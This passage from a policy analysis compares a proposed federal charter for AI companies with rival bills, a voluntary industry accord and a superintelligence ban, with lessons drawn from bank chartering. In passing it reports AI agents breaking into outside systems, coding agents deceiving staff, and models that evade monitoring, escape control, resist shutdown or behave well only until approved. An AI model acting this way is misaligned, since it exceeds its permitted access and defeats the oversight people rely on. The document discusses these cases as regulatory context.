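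A company that cares only about profit will stop a practice if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain. If a practice earns $10 billion and the company expects a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion. Fines rarely come close to that. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company, by then called Meta, of also violating the order that came with the fine, which Meta disputed.

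A much larger case ended in August 2026, a few weeks before Jayapal released the framework. Meta agreed to pay as much as $16.68 billion to settle with 51 attorneys general from both parties, who had accused it of making Facebook and Instagram addictive and harmful to children by design. The Monopoly Busters Caucus (2026), which Jayapal co-chairs, called the settlement a landmark that confirmed the danger of Big Tech surveillance. The sum equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, or more than a quarter of its profit for that year. A penalty that large may well change what other companies do, but it came almost three years after most of the states sued, too late for children who used the apps in the meantime.

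In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell made a more precise version of this argument by comparing liability, which makes companies pay for harm, with rules set in advance. Liability works badly if a company could not afford the full damage or is likely to escape a lawsuit. No AI developer could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start, and a shopper may never learn that an algorithm raised a price. Shavell also found advantages in liability, since companies often know their own risks better than a regulator does and the system costs little when nothing goes wrong. His reasoning therefore favours approval in advance for catastrophic or hidden harms. It gives much less support to a charter condition on copyright, where the owner can usually identify the copying and money can make up for the loss.

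### Where the ideas come from

Federal charters for large companies are an old proposal. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft wanted federal control over the incorporation or licensing of companies that traded across state lines. Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman revived the idea in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976). Congress never adopted it for companies in general.

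Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 is the closest recent predecessor. It would have required any American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Directors would have had to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the board. Political spending would have needed approval from three quarters of both shareholders and directors. At a state attorney general's request, the office could have revoked the charter of a company that broke the law repeatedly and egregiously. The bill never came to a vote.

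Warren wanted to change whose interests all large companies serve, but her bill did not test their products or restrict what they own. Jayapal's proposal covers only AI companies but adds product testing and limits on ownership. AI companies have since provided some evidence that a broad duty to the public is not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of others and a stated public purpose, yet both companies' agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

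The ownership rules derive from Jayapal's Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021. It would have covered online platforms with at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States, and with annual sales or a market value above $600 billion. These platforms could not have owned a business that sold through the platform or otherwise gave them an incentive to disadvantage competitors. Amazon, for example, could not have run a marketplace and sold its own products there. Lina Khan made the scholarly case for this kind of rule in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She then worked on the House antitrust investigation that recommended it, and later chaired the FTC.

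The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 20, but it never reached the floor. *Jayapal and Lawmakers Release Anti-Monopoly Agenda for "A Stronger Online Economy"* (2021), from Rep. Jayapal's office, lists it in a package with a bill to update the fees companies pay when they report mergers. That modest bill became law in 2022. Under Jayapal's bill, the government would have had to sue a platform that kept a forbidden business, whereas under the charter a company would have to show that it had none before it could operate. The charter's ownership rules are also broader, since they apply to small companies and exclude whole industries even where there is no conflict of interest.

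Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extended this thinking to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Sitaraman had been a senior adviser to Warren. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argue that only a few companies control the lower ones. A company that dominates one layer can charge high prices there or favour its own products in the next. They propose remedies from the law of railroads, telephone networks and other utilities, including structural separation, rules that make a cloud company serve all customers on equal terms, and public computing services that compete with private ones. Congress has not imposed separation or equal-service rules on AI companies.

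Their work supports Jayapal's diagnosis of the market, but the remedies don't require a charter. Congress could pass an equal-service rule on its own, and that rule would let Amazon keep both its cloud business and its models.

### If existing law goes unenforced

On *Organized Money*, a podcast of the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Dayen (2026) asked supporters of the framework why the government should write new rules if it does not enforce the laws it has. Jayapal's announcement suggests an answer. Her plan to confirm how existing laws apply to AI would make those laws easier to enforce. Breaking them would also violate the charter, so officials could not settle for a small fine.

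Jayapal can also answer by pointing to cases in which the government enforced antitrust law against the largest platforms and failed to get the result she wanted. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in its monopoly case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the chairs of the Monopoly Busters Caucus called "dead wrong and dangerous". In September 2026 another federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, as Lau and colleagues reported, even though the court had earlier found that Google held illegal monopolies there. A statute requiring separation could have changed these rulings, which more vigorous enforcement would not have done.

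Existing law can do more about safety than Jayapal suggests. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida wins, the court will have imposed something like a charter condition, though on only one company and after a long dispute.

A permission system would also keep a dangerous model off the market if officials did nothing, whereas today their inaction lets it stay on. This is the strongest reply to Dayen's question, but it works only before release. Once a company has approval, catching violations would again depend on officials' willingness to look. A regulator friendly to the industry could also approve everything.

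### One charter or several laws

Jayapal's argument depends most on her claim that larger fines and faster lawsuits could not prevent the harms. If they could, companies would not need permission in advance. The claim is convincing for catastrophic risks, and it justifies requiring approval before release even if the harms have unrelated causes. It does not justify union seats on boards or a ban on owning a pharmacy, which depend on her claim that the harms share a cause. That is true of only some of the harms.

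Supporters of narrower bills also say their bills address root causes. The People-First Chatbot Act of July 2026 would limit how chatbot companies use personal data and let people act against companies that harm them. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the bill "tackles the root of the chatbot problem" in a statement published by Rep. Foushee's office (2026). If misuse of data is the root cause, a data law could address it without restricting who may own a data center.

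Drug regulation is a precedent for dividing the rules among several laws and agencies. A drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a new drug, while other agencies enforce the laws on its mergers and its treatment of workers. But some of the charter's conditions would reinforce each other, which is a reason to pass them together. Unionized employees can report safety problems at less risk to their jobs, and a ban on surveillance is easier to enforce against a company that does not own a social network. Separate statutes could still contain these rules, but only a charter adds a common penalty, under which breaking any one of them puts the whole business at risk.

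The bank charter reached its present form in stages. Congress created the national bank system in 1863, added federal deposit insurance in 1933, restricted what else bank owners may own in 1956 and gave banks duties towards poorer neighbourhoods in 1977. Congress could build an AI charter the same way, starting with approval for the most dangerous models and adding conditions later. Jayapal would object that every addition gives lobbyists another single-issue bill to stall.

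## Opponents and rival plans

The main alternatives to a charter reflect different views of how dangerous AI is. The Trump administration considers heavy regulation the greater danger and wants companies to police themselves. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, want binding rules only for developers whose models could contribute to a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw the most powerful systems. All these plans predate Jayapal's framework, so the arguments for them concern AI regulation in general rather than her proposal.

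### The accord of 29 September

In a June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House took credit for ending "overreaching and harmful" Biden policies, for a plan to remove "onerous regulations", and for a December 2025 order against states' differing AI laws. Trump hesitated over even voluntary oversight. Newsday (2026) reported that he signed the June order on reviewing frontier models less than two weeks after he had postponed a ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

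The administration responded to the September incidents with an accord that month. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised to build internal controls, put a dedicated team in charge of oversight, hire an independent external auditor to check the controls, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The text leaves room for legislation, noting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

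The voluntary safety pact signed by Trump and AI CEOs includes protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also promised to support rapid data center construction. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

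Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name a committee of about ten people to oversee it. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the FTC chairman as one of its vice chairs. Lau and colleagues reported that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January 2027.

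The accord has advantages over a statute. Six leading companies took on these commitments within weeks of the first September disclosures, while Congress could need years to pass a law. A company can also improve its controls as its auditors learn, without waiting for a change to a legal definition. The promises also have some legal force, because the FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers if it tells the public that it has a safeguard and does not provide it.

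### Why critics reject licensing

The wider debate over licensing AI grew rapidly in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that a federal agency should license the most capable models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. On that view, lending law should cover a bank that uses AI to reject mortgage applicants, and medical law should cover a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

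In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers should be free to release new systems without asking permission, and that officials should deal with harms as they appear. He reasons that regulators can already recall dangerous products, courts can award damages and the FTC can punish deception.

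Requiring permission also does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the products it delays. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 law that made drug companies prove a new drug worked before selling it. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, and he concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Delay could matter even more in AI, where developers release new models every few months and a one-year review would span several releases.

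Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that licensing can work. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argue that the cost of building a model with a given capability keeps falling, so more and more people can build the models a regulator wants to restrict. Licensing would also leave the lawful market to fewer companies, and if everyone relies on the same few models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone.

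Another academic objection applies to Jayapal's wish to deal with every harm in a single charter. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argue that goals such as safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness often conflict, and that promising all of them in one law ignores the conflict. To test a model for racial bias, for example, a company may need data on race that a privacy rule forbids it to collect. They also doubt that an agency could turn "trustworthy AI" into standards precise enough to apply.

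Most of this criticism applies more strongly to Jayapal's framework than to Altman's proposal. Altman wanted to license only models above a certain level of capability, while Jayapal would require every AI company to have a charter, however harmless its product. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs counts against any plan that depends on controlling who can build a model.

### What a charter supporter would answer

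A supporter of charters could point to the record of voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested for security before release. In September 2026, those three disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems. The new accord adds auditors and board committees, but ignoring them is not illegal. The FTC can sue for deception only over what a company has told the public, and the company can word its promise loosely or withdraw it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices without such a promise, but it had that power before the accord.

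Voluntary schemes can also favour large companies, a charge that critics usually make against licensing. When the 2023 commitments came out, Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR (2023) that established firms "can kind of game it to benefit them" while newcomers have no say.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the voluntary reviews under Trump's June order work. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocates of AI regulation asked him to publish the review framework, which his administration had kept confidential. The OCC, by contrast, publishes its reasons when it refuses a bank charter.

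The history of drug regulation also supports Jayapal's side of the argument. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries where it was on sale. Lawsuits could not have undone that harm. Jayapal similarly argues that AI's harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them.

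The thalidomide disaster is a good reason to test dangerous products before they are sold, but not to require a charter from a company whose software sorts holiday photos. Critics of licensing have the better case on that point. Obernolte and Trahan try to address both concerns by regulating only the most capable models.

### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would license AI developers' auditors but not the developers themselves. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's law (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would cover companies that have trained such a model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies with more than $500 million would have heavier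 duties.

These large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The draft's threshold for a catastrophe matches California's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or violent crime without real human oversight, or evades control. All covered developers would have to publish a safety report by the time they release a model. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident to the government, and 24 hours to alert the police if lives were in immediate danger.

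A center in the Commerce Department would license the auditors, called independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test a developer's safety measures. Large developers would hire one of these organizations at least every six months and open their records, staff and systems to it. The auditor would then judge whether, with the safety measures in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The duty to prevent harm in Jayapal's proposal, read literally, does not let a model's benefits offset its risk.

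The center would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it with clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil cases require.

A developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. The sections on audits and transparency contain no separate power to block a model. But because developers must follow their own published plans, a court could in principle enforce a company's promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk. A court would have less to enforce if the company's plan promised little.

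Obernolte and Trahan would also stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, not only frontier models. This ban and the audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could still apply their general laws and regulate what happens once a model is in use. In an accompanying article for Bloomberg Government, the sponsors argued that a single national framework could protect Americans and support innovation.

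Preemption troubled even people who liked the rest of the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

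### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised plan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill narrows the preemption and gives the government direct power to stop a model.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by revenue and AI development spending. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a safety report with each new release and report critical incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published risk plan and an annual audit. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period would have to undergo continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization.

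Under the revenue tests, a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, and would need neither a risk plan nor an audit. As developers learn to get more capability from less computing, a dangerous model could also eventually fall below the computing threshold. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could change the law to cover such a model.

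The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without first warning the company if there was no time. A final order would require written findings and could last another 90 days. The government could therefore stop a model for at most 135 days before it had to make a new case.

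The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the result in federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The secretary could order a developer to shut a model down completely, bar certain customers or uses, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a close copy.

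The Act goes further on internal use than Jayapal's outline, which requires testing and approval only before release. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its coding agents had tried to deceive staff. The company and the government could disagree about whether those attempts showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and so whether the clause would require a report.

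The Act would prohibit states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the target. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". That focus is its main advantage over a general charter. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and the government would not have to spread them across thousands of companies. A developer can also tell whether the law applies by counting its computing operations, while the undefined term "AI company" offers no such test. Shavell's argument for acting before harm occurs is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic.

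### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft among a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy. Lau and colleagues describe a lighter version of the same approach. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and could do so only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the scale that the other two bills treat as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but the model could stay in use until one did. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards.

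The draft would also displace some state laws, including California's SB 53. AI safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

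### What the frontier bills leave alone

A charter supporter would object first that all three bills let a developer release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous or that the company has broken a rule. The company knows its model best, yet to stop a release under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI chose in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had gone ahead, the government could have stopped it under the act only by making that finding, whereas a charter would have kept the model off the market until OpenAI showed it was safe.

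The auditors' independence is also doubtful, because developers would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Licensing reduces this risk, but auditors would still want to keep their clients. Under Jayapal's framework, the government would run the tests before release.

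The fines may also be too small. A violation lasting a whole year would cost up to $365 million. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fine would be at most 11 percent of that. The penalty for defying an emergency order is more serious and could reach $3.65 billion over a year.

Most of the harms on Jayapal's list, including Sam's death, surveillance pricing and the wrongful denial of benefits, would not meet the definition of a catastrophe. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the sponsors do not claim to deal with every harm and would let states keep regulating how people use AI. The dispute over whether to require approval by default matters more. Emergency orders are sufficient, and cost far less than general approval, if the government can recognise a dangerous model before its release,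 but they come too late if the danger becomes clear only afterwards.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, eight days before Jayapal released her framework. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported it alongside calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced AI development. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Jayapal used to lead, so progressives do not all favour the same remedy.

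Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

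Sanders's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

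Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed abroad. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing for a share offering that some bills could require the shutdown of frontier AI systems.

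People who want a ban can argue that no regulator could know whether a superintelligent system was safe. A test shows only how a system behaves during the test, and a system more intelligent than its examiners could behave well until they approved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would not get a second chance after a failure. Bank regulation is a poor model for such a risk, because regulators learned much of what they know from banks that failed.

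Some of the people building AI agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

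A charter supporter can answer that Jayapal already wants to ban or restrict models that could escape human control. This describes the danger more directly than a comparison with human intelligence does. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that people use today, and the bill's first definition is broad enough that it might. A ban on superintelligence would also do little about surveillance or market power, and a pause could protect the leading companies, since their existing products would stay on sale while rivals could not develop better ones.

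Jayapal's outline does not require approval to train a model, so the government might not test a dangerous system until it had been built. Anyone who thinks the danger begins during training would need to add a pause on training, or at least a licence requirement for it, to the charter.

### The plans side by side

The table compares what each plan would do if it worked as its sponsors intend.

| Plan | Who is covered | What triggers action | Who decides | What happens to state law |
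|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's framework | Every AI company | Applying for a charter, releasing a high-risk system or violating the charter | Congress charters companies worth $1 billion or more; the Charter Authority handles the rest and oversees testing | Stays in force |
| September accord | Companies that sign | Problems that internal or external auditors find | The companies and their boards | No change |
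| Great American AI Act draft | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue; audits above $500 million | Breaking a duty, including the company's own risk plan | Licensed auditors assess; courts can impose fines and order compliance | States lose laws specifically on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Imminent catastrophic risk, for an order to stop a model | The secretary of commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | States cannot add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
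| Anthropic's draft | Developers of frontier models | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Some laws give way, including California's SB 53 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone, for the ban; developers of advanced AI, for the pause and later approval | Developing superintelligence, or developing advanced AI during the pause | Congress sets the ban; a new department reviews other advanced systems | The sponsors' summary has no provision on it |

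Congress could combine some of these plans, for example by passing the FRONTIER Act now and adding charters later, but it would first have to resolve a conflict between the two. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless Congress changed that clause, the Charter Authority's inspectors could not order a shutdown in such an emergency, as Jayapal wants them to be able to do.

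## Would charters restrain AI companies or protect the largest ones?

A charter requirement controls who may enter an industry as well as how companies in it behave. The frontier bills in Congress would not control entry. Such control gives the government more power over AI companies, but it may also keep out rivals that would put pressure on them. Both effects have occurred in American banking over more than two centuries.

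### When legislatures granted charters one by one

Until the late 1830s, incorporating a bank generally required a special act of a legislature. Congress passed two such acts, for the First and Second Banks of the United States, and both charters expired after political fights.

In 1811, the House put off renewing the First Bank's charter by 65 votes to 64. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against renewal. Many state-chartered banks had opposed it because they competed with the First Bank and hoped to take over the government's deposits.

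The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied to renew the bank's charter in 1832, four years early. Henry Clay, who was running for president against Andrew Jackson, wanted to make the bank an election issue. Congress passed the renewal, but Jackson vetoed it, complaining that the rich and powerful too often "bend the acts of government to their selfish purposes", and then won the election. His complaint had some basis. The bank lent money to members of Congress and newspaper editors, and it paid Senator Daniel Webster as a lawyer while he defended it in the Senate. In December 1833 Webster wrote to Biddle that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

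This history offers Jayapal's supporters some encouragement, because the charter's fixed term let elected officials end the federal privileges of the country's most powerful company by declining to renew them. But rival banks and a presidential campaign influenced the two outcomes more than any careful review of how the banks were run. The Second Bank also survived the veto by getting a charter from Pennsylvania, under which it operated until it collapsed in 1841. An AI company could not do the same, because no state charter would replace the federal one.

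State legislatures had similar troubles. In March 1812 Governor Daniel Tompkins of New York sent the legislature home for two months, citing attempts to bribe members who were considering a charter for the Bank of America (unrelated to today's bank). The legislature approved the charter after it returned. The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn describes in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (2006) how the state's dominant party later used charters to reward its supporters. Legislators granted so few charters that founders would pay bribes to get one, and existing banks would pay to stop a competitor from getting one.

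The states' remedy was "free banking". Michigan passed the first such law in 1837, and New York followed in 1838. Under New York's law, anyone could open a bank by raising at least $100,000 and depositing bonds or mortgages with the state to back the banknotes, without needing connections in the legislature. By 1860 about 18 states had similar laws, and Congress borrowed heavily from New York's law when it created the national bank system in 1863.

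General rules had weaknesses too. Most of Michigan's free banks failed within two years, and state inspectors found that bankers were moving the same gold and silver from bank to bank ahead of each visit. Fixed conditions leave less room for favouritism, but they also make it harder to refuse an applicant who meets them only on paper.

Jayapal's framework would use the newer method, agency approval, for small companies and the older one, a vote of Congress, for large ones. The older method is the most open to influence, and large companies have the most money to spend on it. However, unlike an agency head, members of Congress vote in public and answer to voters. A public vote might be worth the risk for three or four companies with extraordinary power, but the framework would require far more votes than that.

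### Five hundred companies before Congress

In August 2025, CNBC reported that the research firm CB Insights had counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion each, 100 of them founded since 2023. The count is worldwide, so it includes some companies that do no business in the United States. It excludes publicly traded companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it is more than a year old. Five hundred is therefore only a rough figure for how many companies would need approval from Congress.

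The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 public laws. Five hundred separate charter acts would be almost twice as many. If a committee gave each company one day of hearings and sat for 100 days a year, it would need five years to finish the first round.

After that, ten-year charters would bring an average of 50 renewals a year, more than a third of the number of laws Congress passed annually in 2023 and 2024. But if Congress approved all 500 companies in the first two years, all 500 charters would expire within the same two years a decade later, unless the bill staggered the dates. Even if only half the companies needed a charter, Congress would have 250 initial charters to approve and then an average of about 25 renewals a year.

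Congress could put hundreds of companies into one bill, much as the Senate confirms long lists of military promotions in a single vote. This would solve the time problem, but nobody would examine most of the companies. It would also give each member a chance to hold up the whole list over one company, or to trade a vote for a favour to another. Congress could instead hand all approvals to the Charter Authority and keep the power to overrule it by passing a law.

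The $1 billion line would also affect how companies raise money. Suppose the Charter Authority has chartered a start-up worth $600 million, and investors then offer $150 million for an eighth of the company, valuing it at $1.2 billion. As soon as the deal closes, the start-up needs an act of Congress. It could stay below the line by asking for a price just under $1 billion and giving the investors better terms elsewhere in the contract, or it could postpone the valuation by borrowing money that converts into shares later. It could also sell itself to a company that already has a charter from Congress. A sale would reduce competition, and it would appeal most to the fastest-growing start-ups.

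A bill could avoid the worst of this by letting a company keep its existing charter until it expires. Some companies would then operate for years without the approval that similar rivals had needed, but they could at least raise money.

### How many new banks opened

Critics of charters fear that, even without Congress, the ordinary procedure would deter new companies. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) reports an average of 63 applications and 52 approvals a year for new national banks from 1990 to 2009, compared with about four applications and two approvals from 2010 to 2024. The share of applications that the OCC approved fell from 83 percent to 54 percent, but most of the decline in new banks came from the drop in applications. In an August statement, the OCC (2026) blamed earlier regulators for discouraging applicants.

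Two Federal Reserve economists found a more complicated explanation for the drop in new banks. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) counted new banks with either a state or a federal charter. An average of more than 130 opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. The economists modelled where and when founders open banks, using each county's population, income, unemployment and credit records along with national interest rates. Interest rates matter because a new bank keeps much of its money in short-term assets and has no older loans that still earn a higher rate, so it earns very little when rates are close to zero.

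Their main model predicted 136 new banks for 2006. Under the economic conditions of 2013, but without any effect from the rules that followed the financial crisis, it predicted 34. On this estimate, 75 percent of the decline would have happened with no change in regulation. They also found that existing banks were opening fewer branches in new areas. Rules that applied only to new banks, such as the extension of their probation period from three years to seven, could not explain that.

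Regulation did not necessarily cause the other 25 percent. Either low interest rates or new rules alone might have been enough to deter some founders, so the two effects overlap. The new rules also arrived at about the same time as a greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich could conclude only that regulation by itself might have caused between 0 and 93 percent of the decline.

Interest rates have since risen, but few new banks have opened. In 2023, when the Federal Reserve's main rate went above 5 percent, only nine did. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) found that technology had the largest effect on the formation of new banks from 1960 to 2023. Large banks can spread the cost of software over millions of customers and serve distant towns through an app, so there are fewer places where a new bank can make a profit.

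Their model predicts 182 new banks in an average year. A typical increase in technology investment lowers that number by 88, a typical increase in the capital a new bank must raise lowers it by 57, and a typical increase in federal regulation lowers it by 34. The measure of regulation is crude because it counts the pages of federal rules for the whole economy. Still, Jones and colleagues doubt that deregulation could return the number of new banks to its old level. They estimate that cutting both regulation and capital requirements under 2023 conditions would add 5 to 13 banks a year, depending on the calculation.

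Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, more confidently blames regulation. He told a House committee that the rules passed after 2008 had entrenched the largest banks and created a "too-small-to-succeed" environment, in which the number of banks with less than $1 billion in assets fell by half (FindKnowDo's *OCC Touts Progress on New Bank Formation*). But Jones and colleagues show that each recovery in new charters since 1983 was weaker than the one before, so the decline began well before those rules.

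Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies could compete even without a charter, just as technology would have favoured large banks under any rules. But entry into the rest of the AI industry is booming, and founders who hope to build a billion-dollar company may put up with paperwork that would deter someone opening a small-town bank. The banking studies give no reason to expect a charter to stop AI start-ups altogether, but they do suggest that its conditions may matter more than its fees. Adams and Gramlich found that the median state charged $3,000 to apply for a bank charter but required $1.5 million in capital.

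### What inspectors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Fewer competitors might be acceptable if charters made the remaining companies safe. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a California charter, failed in March 2023 even though inspectors had found many of its weaknesses in advance. The state and the Federal Reserve supervised it jointly. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

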